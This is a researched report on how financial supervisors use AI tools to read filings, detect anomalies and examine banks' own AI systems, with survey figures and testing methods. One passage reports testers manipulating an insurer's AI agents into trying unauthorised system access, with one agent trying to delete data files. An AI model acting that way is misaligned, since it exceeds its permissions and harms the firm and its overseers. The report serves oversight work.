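# How financial supervisors use AI to oversee the AI of banks and other firms

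## How financial supervision works and what supervisory technology is

Financial supervisors, also called authorities, check that banks, insurers, brokers, asset managers and payment companies ("firms" in this report) are financially sound and obey the rules. In some countries the supervisor is the central bank, in others it is a separate regulator, and many countries split the job between several bodies. Supervisors have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to get through documents and data. Firms have adopted AI faster, for lending, fraud checks and much else, so supervisors now also have to assess firms' AI systems, and AI may help them do it.

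### What a supervisor does

Supervisors learn much of what they know about a firm from the regular returns it files on its capital, loans and losses, and from longer documents. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), which surveyed 42 authorities about their use of AI, gives a fair picture of how much supervisors have to read. Payment companies submit long auditors' reports on their compliance with the rules, some as scanned pages and others as slides. Supervisors read the minutes of board meetings to judge how well the directors govern. Large banks must keep recovery plans, which set out how they would restore their financial strength after a severe shock, and supervisors must check that each plan contains what the law requires. Examiners also inspect firms on site, where they go through files, question staff and follow up problems from earlier visits.

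No authority has enough staff to inspect every firm closely every year. Supervisors therefore rank firms by risk and spend most of their time on the riskiest, so a lower-risk firm may go a long time without a visit. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) explains that supervisors using this risk-based approach look for assurance that a firm understands the risks it is taking and has the controls to manage them. If the controls are weak, the supervisor can order the firm to correct them. For serious breaches, it can usually fine the firm or restrict its business.

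Types of financial supervision differ in what they are meant to protect. In soundness supervision, the supervisor checks whether a firm could absorb its losses and still pay what it owes. In conduct supervision, the supervisor checks whether a firm sells customers suitable products, treats them fairly and handles their complaints. Market supervision, usually done by a securities commission, covers trading, particularly manipulation, insider dealing and misleading disclosure. Many authorities also monitor the stability of the whole financial system, since firms that each look safe can still fail together.

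One AI system can concern several of these supervisors at once. Suppose a bank's lending model predicts defaults well on average but turns down reliable borrowers from one ethnic group. A soundness supervisor who looks only at loan losses may find nothing wrong, while a conduct supervisor would find a serious breach.

### What firms do with AI, and why it strains supervision

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes the main uses. In credit scoring, a model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, using financial records and sometimes other data such as payment behaviour. One regional bank in the report used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, to monitor its loans to small businesses. In 2022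 its models flagged more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. The models therefore had a low rate of misses (real problems that a tool fails to flag). The case study gives no figure for false alarms (healthy borrowers flagged by mistake), so it isn't possible to tell how good the models were.

Firms have also long used AI to detect fraud, and they have started to deploy AI agents for this, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. At one large international bank, an agent looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts review each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. In customer service, chatbots handle routine questions, payments and loan requests. Trading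 firms use machine learning to forecast volatility and build portfolios. As of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board saw little evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was trading entirely on its own, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) argues that AI is hard to supervise because it has removed most of what let examiners check a traditional bank scorecard. The scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, each backed by a stated reason and a document. An examiner could read it, follow the arithmetic and ask why income counted for more than age.

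Banks increasingly rent AI models that vendors run on their own computers. The bank sends questions to the model but may never see its training data or inner workings, so it has little to show an examiner. The product is often built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model used in many applications. Vendors can also change the model underneath a product "without adequate notice", in the words of the Financial Stability Board, so the system in use may no longer be the one an examiner tested. The same question can produce different answers, because a large language model (LLM), which has learned to read and write from vast amounts of text, normally picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. One correct reply to a test question is therefore weak evidence that later replies will be correct.

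Renting from the same few vendors also exposes firms to the same failures. Juneja and Sane describe a ransomware attack on a single technology provider in India that cut roughly three hundred small banks off from the payments network. The attack did not involve AI, but a flawed model that many banks share could spread harm in the same way.

Some AI systems in finance do not fit their picture. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European bank supervisors held with 13 banks about credit scoring and fraud detection. These banks had generally built their models in house, though they often ran them on outside cloud services, and none let a model go on learning after deployment. The sample is small, and the supervisors caution against generalising from it. Still, it suggests that some credit models stay fixed while examiners study them, and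 that rented models that change over time are more typical of products built on LLMs.

AI agents are even harder to monitor because they can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. The Financial Stability Board considers real-time human monitoring impractical as firms use more agents, and adds that effective monitoring may in some cases need another AI agent. The Board published the final version of its report on 15 October 2026, with more on agents and outside vendors. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news account of that version, highlights the case of a large life insurer whose testers found that they could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

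### Model risk management and effective challenge

Banks have long relied on mathematical models, and they manage the dangers through model risk management, the rules and practices by which an institution tests, approves and monitors its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on those estimates. The harm can come from a faulty model or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose. For example, a scoring model that works well for salaried employees may fail badly if a bank uses it for small businesses.

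The main safeguard is validation, which normally comes before first use. Reviewers check whether the model's design and assumptions suit its purpose. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, for instance whether borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. After approval, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because changes in products, customers and markets can make it less accurate. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate and monitor vendors' models too, even if the vendor never shares the code or data.

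Who checks a model matters as much as how they check it. Effective challenge is critical review by people who have the skill to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get something changed. A reviewer can lack any one of these while having the others. A skilled analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks independence, an outside expert whose findings are ignored lacks standing, and a senior committee that cannot follow the mathematics lacks skill.

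The American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are new and changing fast, and it is written for banks rather than the authorities that supervise them. Its underlying ideas still apply to these kinds of AI and to those authorities. An authority that uses a model to decide which banks to inspect runs model risk of its own, and someone has to be able to challenge the model.

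However, comparing a model's outputs with results is a part of the method that transfers badly, because it requires a ground truth, meaning a verified correct answer to score the outputs against. Lenders eventually get one for loans, when they see whether borrowers repay. But if a tool reads board minutes and rates a bank's governance as weak, supervisors may never be able to verify the rating, since the bank might fail for an unrelated reason or survive for years with a bad board.

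### From spreadsheets to agents

Supervisory technology, or suptech, is the software and data tools that a supervisor uses for its own oversight work. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for innovative technology such as big data, machine learning and other AI, and *The suptech generations* (2019) also reserves it for big data and AI. The broader definition is more useful for judging whether a tool deserves trust, because older software can also mislead a supervisor.

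The term "suptech" dates from 2017, but the tools are older. BFA Global's *The Emergence of 'SupTech'* distinguishes four generations of them. In the first, staff typed figures into spreadsheets, spot-checked them for errors and assembled fixed reports by hand, and many authorities still work this way. The second generation automated the collection, storage and display of data. Machine learning then allowed supervisors to search the data for unusual patterns. In October 2025 the BIS, which serves central banks, listed supervision among the four main areas in which authorities were already using machine learning. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led supervisors to experiment with LLMs, which they use to summarise filings, draft inspection reports and look up regulations. AI agents are the newest development, and according to S&P Global's *Closing the gap*, only a handful of supervisors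 had got as far as prototypes and low-risk tests.

Shortages of staff and time drive much of the interest in suptech. Prenio links this interest to the limited resources of many authorities and to recent episodes of banking stress, which showed how important it is to spot weaknesses early. The tools are also increasingly used for tasks that require judgement. A clerk can check whether software has collected the right number from a bank's returns, but two experienced examiners might disagree about whether an LLM was right to label a firm "partly compliant".

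### Supervising firms with AI, and examining firms' AI

Supervisors can put AI to two quite different uses, and the evidence for one says little about the other.

The first is to supervise firms in general. One authority in Prenio's survey of generative AI built a tool for the auditors' reports that payment companies send in every year, which are long and follow no common format. The tool extracts the text, including text inside images and tables. An LLM then summarises it by topic and sorts it by level of compliance with the regulations. Supervisors see the results on a dashboard and use them to help choose which companies to examine next and which might deserve enforcement action. The tool works the same way whether or not the companies use AI.

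The second use is to examine a firm's AI system directly. Juneja and Sane propose that supervisors build their own collection of test cases from past incidents, complaints and examinations, and run them against every important AI system in the banks they oversee, much as they already run stress-test scenarios against every balance sheet. A fault found at one bank would then become a test for the others. One suitable test, which they describe for credit models, is to submit two loan applications that are identical except for details hinting at the applicant's race or gender, and see whether the answers differ.

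This is a proposal, and supervisors would not need AI for much of it. For example, a simple program can compare two loan decisions. But testing a chatbot would require grading thousands of free-text replies, and the obvious candidate for that is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another AI system. The firm's model is then the overseen model, and the LLM judge that examines it is the overseeing model.

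The two uses differ in what the tool examines, whatever the subject of the inquiry. An LLM that summarises a bank's validation report on its credit model processes only the document, so it will repeat the report's mistakes because it never queries the model itself. Most tools in use today read documents in this way. Supervisors also do a lot of work on firms' AI without using AI themselves. Singh and colleagues drew on an annual data collection and workshops, and on-site inspections have also covered banks' use of AI. In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit to help its members oversee firms' AI systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding and says it covers systems from traditional machine learning to agents.

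For both uses, the central question is what justifies a supervisor's reliance on such a tool. Authorities most often measure a tool's popularity with staff, which is a poor justification. Among those in Prenio's 2024 survey that assessed whether a tool had succeeded, almost all looked at how much people used it, and more than a third looked at how much time it saved. Only a small minority counted the supervisory problems it had identified. The emphasis may be changing. The World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026) describes reliability and trustworthiness as main themes when supervisors met at SupTech Week 2025.

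Everyday use will not settle the question either, because it reveals false alarms far more readily than missed violations. If the tool that reads payment companies' reports raises a false alarm, examiners visit the company and find it in order. But no visit follows when the tool misses a company that is breaking the rules, so the authority may learn of the mistake only when customers lose money. To find the misses sooner, someone has to check a sample of the companies that the tool passed as compliant.

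## Which AI tools supervisors use, and for what

The AI tools that supervisors use every day are mostly for translating, summarising and searching documents. A smaller group is used to find unusual figures or monitor trading. Tools for testing a firm's own AI are much rarer, and most are still experimental.

Public accounts of suptech often don't make clear whether a tool already works or is one an authority hopes to build. Sorting tools into three stages helps. In an experiment, staff are still building the tool or trying it out. In a pilot, a limited group uses it on real cases. In routine use, supervisors can use it in their ordinary work, though they may be free to ignore it.

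### Reading documents

In early 2025, Prenio found that most of the generative AI tools supervisors already had in use were for basic document work. Supervisors used them to draft and edit inspection reports, decisions and letters to firms, or to summarise and translate news articles and filings. Much of this work needed no special software, and staff widely used public products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

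Athena, which belongs to the European Central Bank (ECB), is one of the best-documented purpose-built tools. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area together with national authorities, and in January 2025 it directly supervised 113 banking groups. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes how inspectors use Athena during on-site inspections, when a bank sends them many documents, often in its national language. Athena translates the documents into English, and the inspector selects the relevant ones and enters a list of questions. A generative model then answers the questions from those documents and any other data the inspector has pointed to, and cites its exact sources. The inspector decides what to do with the answers.

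Athena also draws on news articles and supervisors' past assessments, according to Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, which reports that the ECB planned for more than 1,000 supervisors to search more than 5 million documents with it. The tool is in routine use. *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025), a speech by an ECB representative on its supervisory board, lists Athena among the tools that supervisors across Europe already use. Machado sees the main gain as depth rather than speed, because supervisors can review more material and link more sources before they reach a conclusion, but the speech gives no measurements of this.

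The citations are probably the most valuable part of the design, because an inspector can open the cited page and check whether it supports the answer. They help less with omissions. If Athena misses the one memo in which a bank's risk officer objected to a large loan, the inspector will get a well-sourced answer that omits the objection, and no citation will lead to the memo.

### Searching the rules

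Supervisors, especially new staff, also spend a lot of time looking for the right regulation in their own rulebooks. Several authorities in Prenio's survey were building chatbots to help. These chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a fixed collection of documents for passages related to the question and an LLM uses those passages to write the answer. The LLM therefore relies less on its training data, which may include repealed rules or those of another country.

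One of the three chatbots suggests follow-up questions and lets users limit the search to national or regional rules. The developers of another were worried about hallucinations (fluent but false answers), so they added a dictionary of acronyms, which are common in regulatory texts, and software that ranks passages by meaning instead of by shared keywords. A third authority was considering a version that also uses a map of how the rules relate to one another. This might help when an answer depends on a definition in one law and an exemption in another, but the authority was still comparing the long-term computing costs. All three chatbots were in development in early 2025, so they count as experiments.

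The ECB wants supervisors to be able to search figures in the same way, by asking questions in plain English instead of writing database code. They would be searching Agora, its central store of data on banks, which combines information that was held in separate systems. Hoppe wrote in May 2025 that users could already "chat" with their data, but Machado said five months later that this would come "soon", so it is safest to call this a pilot.

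Other assistants serve the public. *Closing the gap*, an S&P Global study by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, mentions virtual assistants at the Bank of Portugal and the Banco de Moçambique that answer citizens' questions about retail banking products based on national regulations. Any wrong answer from these assistants reaches a customer without a supervisor in between.

### Reviewing what firms submit

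Unlike search tools, review tools compare a firm's document with the requirements and propose an assessment. The ECB routinely uses one called Heimdall to help with "fit and proper" assessments, in which supervisors check whether a person is suitable to join a bank's board or take another key post. Most of the ECB's supervisory decisions are fit and proper decisions.

The bank fills in a questionnaire about the candidate. Heimdall translates it into English, checks the answers against a set of criteria and flags possible problems. Supervisors at the ECB and the national authority then assess the candidate, and they can look up how earlier cases ended. Machado says that "Heimdall does not decide." Hoppe credits the tool with helping to cut the time for an assessment from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024. Because this only compares one year with the next, other changes at the ECB may explain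 some of the reduction. Faster assessments also don't show that supervisors now catch more unsuitable directors.

Fernández and colleagues describe two more review tools. The French supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, developed Veridic, which reads the key information documents for life insurance products. It extracts each product's features and ranks the products by complexity, so that supervisors can decide which to look at first. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, worked with the University of Trento on a tool that searches green bond disclosures for misleading claims about sustainability. An analysis that once took four hours now takes ten minutes. Fernández and colleagues do not say whether either tool is still being tested or is fully in use, so it is unclear whether examiners rely on them routinely.

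The most ambitious review tools in Prenio's survey were still experiments. One authority was building a tool to review banks' recovery plans. It checks whether a plan contains each required element, classifies what it finds, gives its reasons and marks the parts that need a closer look. Technical staff run the tool centrally and send the results in a spreadsheet to supervisors, who make the final evaluation. Standard assessment templates make this task easier to automate because they set out what the model should look for in plans that vary widely in format.

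Another authority was developing an LLM tool to analyze board minutes. It would measure how far each director dominates the discussion, map the topics and the range of opinions, and compare results over time. It would also rate the institution's reputational risk. An examiner can read the minutes to check whether one director did most of the talking, but can't check the risk rating that way.

### Finding anomalies in figures

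Anomaly detection mostly works on numbers. The software looks for records that do not fit with the rest, and a person then finds out why. The ECB has used a tool called OSICredit for credit risk inspections since 2020. The inspected bank submits a file with details of each loan, and OSICredit automatically checks the quality of the data. A large mortgage portfolio may have millions of borrowers, so inspectors can read only a sample of the credit files. They can choose the sample themselves or let machine learning pick out files of particular interest. They then review the files one by one and record their findings in OSICredit.

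Inspectors routinely use OSICredit. They judge each loan themselves, but the tool's model influences which loans they see. They would find the bad loans it misses only by also reviewing files chosen at random.

The ECB also runs some simpler checks. In a stress test, banks estimate their losses under severe economic conditions, and a system called STAR flags outliers. Supervisors also use STAR to compare their own models' projections with the banks'. Hoppe does not describe STAR as AI. The ECB and the national authorities also run more than one hundred software robots, which carry out fixed sequences of routine steps up to 15 times faster than staff can. Robots like these probably should not be included in a survey of AI, though a survey of suptech may include them.

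Navi, another ECB tool in routine use, maps who owns and funds whom as a network. When a bank applies for a merger, supervisors use Navi to trace its owners and spot conflicts of interest. When a financial company outside the banking sector gets into trouble, they can use it to see which banks might lose money. Algorithms can also search the network for unusual patterns that a person would struggle to find in a spreadsheet.

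A few authorities are using or developing AI agents. One central bank, which Fernández and colleagues interviewed but do not name, has deployed an agent that analyses the risks of supervised firms, picks out the high-risk categories and suggests next steps to human analysts. The central bank says that reviews that took a week now take less than a day, and that the agent can raise issues a manual check might miss. Some other authorities are developing several agents, each assigned to one data source, and staff can question them through a central chatbot.

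The South Korean Financial Services Commission's approach to voice phishing, in which criminals trick people over the phone, relies on a shared detection model. About 130 financial institutions help to train the model through federated learning, so it learns from each institution's data without anyone collecting all of it in one place. The system is more a shared defence against fraud than a check on the institutions themselves.

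### Watching markets, news and complaints

Of the 28 tasks surveyed in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), market surveillance is the one for which regulators have adopted AI most widely. Among the 74 regulators for whom this task was relevant, 31% were piloting AI or had fully deployed it, but only 9% had fully deployed it. The corresponding shares were 24% and 5% for supervision and inspection processes, and 17% and 6% for monitoring banks' solvency and liquidity.

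The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works with a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech of 24 June 2026, its chief executive said the FCA was "exploring agentic AI as our 'first responder'" in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other professionals trade (Rathi, 2026). The FCA hopes to tackle market abuse faster by using the technology alongside supervisors' judgement. The agents were still an experiment at the time of the speech, although some accounts say the FCA already uses them to monitor these markets. Rathi did not explain what the agents would be allowed to do on their own.

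The ECB's Delphi tool brings together market indicators and news about each bank on one dashboard. Supervisors hope to notice a panic early enough to react. In May 2025 Hoppe said supervisors were still working on Delphi and that alerts based on social media would come later. By October Machado described a dashboard that already included social media, so Delphi had probably reached at least the pilot stage.

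FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, has a dashboard to reveal concentrated risks in crypto assets early. It combines the holdings that firms report every quarter with each token's daily market price, according to a talk by FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, reported in GFTN's *The Global State of SupTech*. This calculation does not obviously require AI. The holdings data can also be out of date, because a firm may have bought or sold a large position since its last quarterly report.

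Some surveillance takes place outside public authorities. Fernández and colleagues describe a system at Deutsche Börse, an exchange operator, that links the mood of social media posts to trading patterns across more than 70,000 assets. It looks for signs of manipulation in near real time.

Supervisors also use AI to handle complaints, another large body of text. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 21% of the 103 regulators that handle complaints were piloting or had deployed AI to do so, and 8% had fully deployed it. In early 2025, one authority in Prenio's survey, which supports a system for settling disputes between firms and their customers, was building a chatbot on the system's past decisions. Staff would be able to search for similar cases by meaning, ask how they ended and get a draft summary. The authority wants similar cases to be treated consistently,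 which is hard when there are so many, but the chatbot may also lead staff to repeat bad decisions.

### How many supervisors use AI

Published figures for the share of supervisors that use AI run from 2% to more than 75%. The 2% comes from the *State of SupTech Report 2025* by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions, which Fernández and colleagues quote. Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, gives the report's sample size. The highest figure comes from *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, which presents the benchmark for 2026 from the trade publication Central Banking. Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026) summarises IOSCO's survey of securities regulators.

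| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Institute (Prenio) | 42 authorities, January to March 2025 | Generative AI in supervision | 32 experimenting with, developing or using it; 12 of them using it |
| IOSCO (Starling Insights) | 49 securities regulators, early 2025 | Suptech of all kinds | AI among the leading enablers; no headline rate of AI use |
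| State of SupTech (Fernández and colleagues) | 148 authorities in 105 countries, 2025 | Generative AI | 36% not applicable, 30% exploring, 16% piloting, 16% limited deployment, 2% sustained deployment |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 regulators, October 2025 to January 2026 | AI of any kind | 8% very limited or none, 40% exploring, 33% piloting, 18% scaling up, 2% "transforming" |
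| Central Banking | 35 institutions, 2026 benchmark | AI of any kind in supervision | 74% using it, up from 24% in the 2025 benchmark |

The two extremes can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose an authority lets twenty analysts summarise filings with a chatbot. Central Banking's benchmark would count it as a user, because it counts every respondent that did not choose "no AI use at present". The State of SupTech survey would probably place it under pilots or limited deployment. It would be in the 2% only if it had sustained deployment with continuous improvement, a category that Fernández and colleagues also describe as widespread implementation.

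The two surveys also cover different technology. An authority that has used machine learning on trading data for years but does not allow chatbots counts as an AI user in one survey and may answer "not applicable" in the other.

The choice of threshold alone can produce almost the whole range of adoption figures. Of the 130 regulators that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2 described their use of AI as transforming, 25 were at least scaling it up, 68 were at least piloting it and 120 were at least exploring it. A report could therefore accurately put adoption at 2%, 19%, 52% or 92%. The Cambridge figure of 2% matches the State of SupTech figure only by coincidence, as the Cambridge figure covers all kinds of AI and refers to how far AI has changed the organisation.

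The samples also lean towards organisations that are interested in AI. Prenio surveyed members of a network for exchanging experience with suptech, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond to its voluntary survey. Even among Prenio's respondents, most of the 12 authorities with tools in use let supervisors choose whether to use them, and only one had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

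The samples behind Central Banking's sharp rise are so small that a change in who replied could shift the result considerably. *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* gives a sample of 33 institutions for the 2025 benchmark, so the increase is from about 8 institutions to 26. The 2026 article gives the share as "more than 75%", but its figures come to 74.3%. Some of the growth is surely real, because summarisation is the most common use and any authority with an office chatbot can start doing it. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) shows slower growth in emerging and developing economies, where 30% of authorities were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis in 2025, up from 17% in 2024.

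IOSCO published its survey in June 2026, but Starling Insights' *Fulfilling the Supervisory Mandate through SupTech* (2026) dates the fieldwork to March and April 2025, before either of the Cambridge surveys was complete. The respondents oversee more than 75% of the world's securities markets by value. IOSCO concludes that suptech "is no longer experimental", and FINMA (2025), which led the survey, describes a move from pilot projects to a strategic priority. Both statements cover all suptech, including software with no AI in it. *Making suptech work* (2025), a BIS working paper based on 112 authorities in 97 countries, found that many were experimenting but only a few had moved from pilots to full use. This finding fits poorly with both statements, although an authority can make suptech a priority well before it works.

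Adoption looks higher when counting tools instead of authorities. Fernández and colleagues examined a catalogue of 390 suptech tools, 304 of which involve AI. Authorities had deployed 61% of the AI tools, compared with 76% of the tools without AI. The remaining AI tools were prototypes or proofs of concept. A few active authorities can account for many of the entries, so the catalogue can include many deployed tools even if adoption is low elsewhere. Digital Transformation Solutions, which contributed to the study, owns the catalogue.

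The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 28% of regulators were at least piloting agentic AI, far more than the handful that Fernández and colleagues saw. Much of this gap may also come from differing definitions, in this case of an agent. Many early examples are assistants that summarise meetings or help with coding, and a respondent could reasonably class these as agents or as ordinary chatbots.

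The surveys suggest that by early 2026 between a third and three quarters of authorities had at least a pilot of some form of AI, but very few depended on it. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 31% of regulators in advanced economies were scaling up their use of AI, compared with 9% in emerging and developing economies. According to a World Bank summary in the same report, the authorities in poorer countries that had more sophisticated tools had usually been experimenting with AI for six to eight years, since well before ChatGPT.

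About 65% of the regulators surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used internal workflows built on external foundation models, while 24% used no foundation models. OpenAI was the most common provider, used by 48% of regulators and 76% of the financial firms surveyed. Many supervisors therefore read firms' documents using models from the same company that supplies those firms.

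## How a supervisor can examine a firm's AI

A supervisor who wants to know whether a lender's AI treats customers properly can ask the lender about it, read the lender's own test reports, run new tests, or watch the system at work. Each method examines the system more directly than the one before, and usually requires more access and skill. Many authorities have not yet started asking firms about their AI. A supervisor can also use an LLM judge to grade the system's answers, once a test or a log has supplied them.

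### Asking firms what AI they use

A supervisor can question firms about their AI without technical access, as long as it has the power to demand information from them. The questions can be simple. *Artificial intelligence in the South African financial sector* (2025) includes a questionnaire for firms in the country. Firms picked a band for their planned AI spending in 2024, from under 1 million rand to over 30 million. They also counted their AI applications in each business area and sorted them into low, medium and high materiality. The questionnaire defines material information as significant information, which leaves each firm to decide what counts, so two banks could easily rate the same customer chatbot differently.

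Survey answers also go out of date. British regulators survey firms' AI every two years, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI revolution navigating the regulatory landscape in UK financial services*, and the November 2024 results showed that the vast majority of firms already used it. About a year later, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide were at least piloting agentic AI. A supervisor who asks every two years can miss most of a shift like that. Between surveys, authorities can look for indirect signs, such as patents, recruitment and research spending. The Financial Stability Board includes these in its menu of indicators, along with direct counts of AI applications, according to a summary by A-Team Insight.

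Few authorities collect any of this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about 120 regulators what data they gather on AI in the firms they oversee:

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI firms use, and for what | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside vendors | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
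| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Market movements that AI causes firms to share | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The 5% for discrimination is the most worrying figure because the victims are badly placed to complain. Rejected loan applicants rarely find out how the lender treated similar applicants.

Authorities are short of skills too. In the State of SupTech survey of 148 supervisors, which Fernández and colleagues quote, 54% reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation in general. These are self-assessments, and an authority that has never tried to test a chatbot may not know what it lacks.

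When a supervisor asks a firm which AI systems it uses, an LLM could compare the firm's answers with its annual report, job advertisements and vendor contracts, and list any systems the firm left out. This check would still miss a system that appears in none of those documents, such as an AI feature that a vendor switched on inside software the firm already had. Even a complete list would not show whether the systems work.

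### The IOSCO toolkit

IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) is mainly meant to help securities regulators ask better questions and check the answers. IOSCO also issued the tools as a separate extract that examiners can take into on-site inspections, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

The toolkit has three layers, which Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, explained in an interview, IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). The top layer lists areas of risk, including governance, model risk, disclosure to investors, effects on markets, and cybersecurity. Supervisors can use it to decide where to look. The middle layer has questions to ask firms about governance, outside vendors, disclosure, and record-keeping, and sources for checking the answers. The bottom layer has indicators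 for tracking AI use over time, across firms and sectors.

Nathanail expects a firm to be able to show what criteria it used to choose its AI vendor, that it understood what it was buying, and how it monitors the model now. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) mentions three kinds of records: inventories of AI systems, logs of the outcomes they generate, and explanations of their logic. Firms should also have continuity plans that cover an AI outage.

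Supervisors are also supposed to find out how much control people actually have. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, an article by the software vendor ipushpull, lists the toolkit's four levels of human oversight. A person may make every decision, approve each step the AI proposes, monitor the AI and step in when necessary, or not review its actions in real time. The supervisor should establish which level applies instead of taking the firm's word for it. If a firm reports that an employee approves every payment its agent proposes, but the log shows one employee approving 400 payments in ten minutes, the firm has overstated its oversight.

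The indicators need more interpretation. In the same interview, the host mentioned tracking how many AI pilots firms turn into full applications, and how the others failed. A firm that abandons most of its pilots may have poor technology, or strict controls that stop poor technology from reaching customers. A supervisor can use the number to decide which firm to call, but can't determine from it which explanation is right.

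IOSCO deliberately kept the toolkit general. Nathanail said that "securities regulators will never out-innovate the market" and that detailed instructions about particular models would soon be outdated. That seems right, but it means that a supervisor who asks firms how they test their chatbots has to work out alone what a good answer would be.

### Reading the firm's validation documents

Supervisors can also read the reports that a firm's own reviewers write after testing a model, without needing access to the model itself. An LLM could check hundreds of these reports for required tests that are missing and flag oddities, such as a model whose reported accuracy has not changed in three years even though the bank has entered two new markets.

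An LLM can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 65% of 263 firms did not monitor their AI models for bias or discrimination. Some of these firms may use AI only for internal work where bias matters little. For a lender, though, this would be a serious gap, and an LLM could only point out that the results are missing.

Supervisors need to take particular care with explanations of a model's decisions. Many models are too complex to read directly, so firms estimate which factors drove a decision. One common method, LIME, makes small changes to the details of a single application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model only for similar applications. Another method, SHAP, divides the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among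 the factors. If income and postcode are correlated, SHAP can attribute some of one factor's influence to the other.

Half of the firms in the Cambridge survey used explainability methods, but AI vendors rated 52% of their financial clients as having little or no expertise in using such tools. A validation report may therefore contain a chart of "top factors" that the bank's own staff would struggle to defend. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* notes that regulators worry most about models that deal with clients or perform core functions such as underwriting, which are also the models whose reports supervisors most need to trust.

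### Testing with constructed cases

To test a system, a supervisor needs to send it inputs and see the outputs. The firm can provide a test account or run a copy of the system for the examiners. For a public chatbot, an ordinary customer login may be enough. The supervisor does not have to see inside the model, so the method also suits models that a firm rents.

Constructed cases are useful because the supervisor controls what differs between them. Juneja and Sane propose pairs of loan applications that differ only in a hint of the applicant's race or gender. With a fixed scoring model, a single pair can show that the hint mattered for that applicant. If the system is built on an LLM, its answers vary, so the supervisor has to submit each version many times and compare the approval rates. If one version is approved 90 times out of 100 and the other 88 times, chance could easily explain the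 gap, but it could not plausibly explain a gap between 90 and 60.

AI can produce test cases in bulk. An LLM can write the same question as a pensioner, a student or someone with poor English might put it, and it can keep altering questions that nearly caused a failure until one does. But a test can't reveal a fault that none of its cases trigger. In comments on the FCA's plans for AI testing, the Royal Statistical Society also warns that performance measures may not carry over from one task to another, that relying on standard test sets can mislead, and that small changes can alter a model's performance significantly. A chatbot that correctly answers "Can I pause my repayments?" might fail on "skint til friday what happens if i dont pay".

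When a test fails, the examiner learns that the altered application got a worse result but not why. The firm still has to find the cause.

### Monitoring logs and live behaviour

Examiners can use logs to see how the system has treated real customers, but this requires much more access. The firm has to record inputs, outputs, the model version and any human intervention, and then either hand over sensitive customer data or let examiners search it on the firm's premises.

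AI can search far more of these records than examiners could read. Anomaly detection might find that refusals jumped on the day of a software update, and an LLM could pick out every conversation in which a borrower mentioned losing a job. Errors present from the start are harder to find. If a chatbot has given the same wrong answer about early repayment fees since its launch, nothing in the log will look unusual. A lending log also contains no evidence of whether the people the model refused would have repaid.

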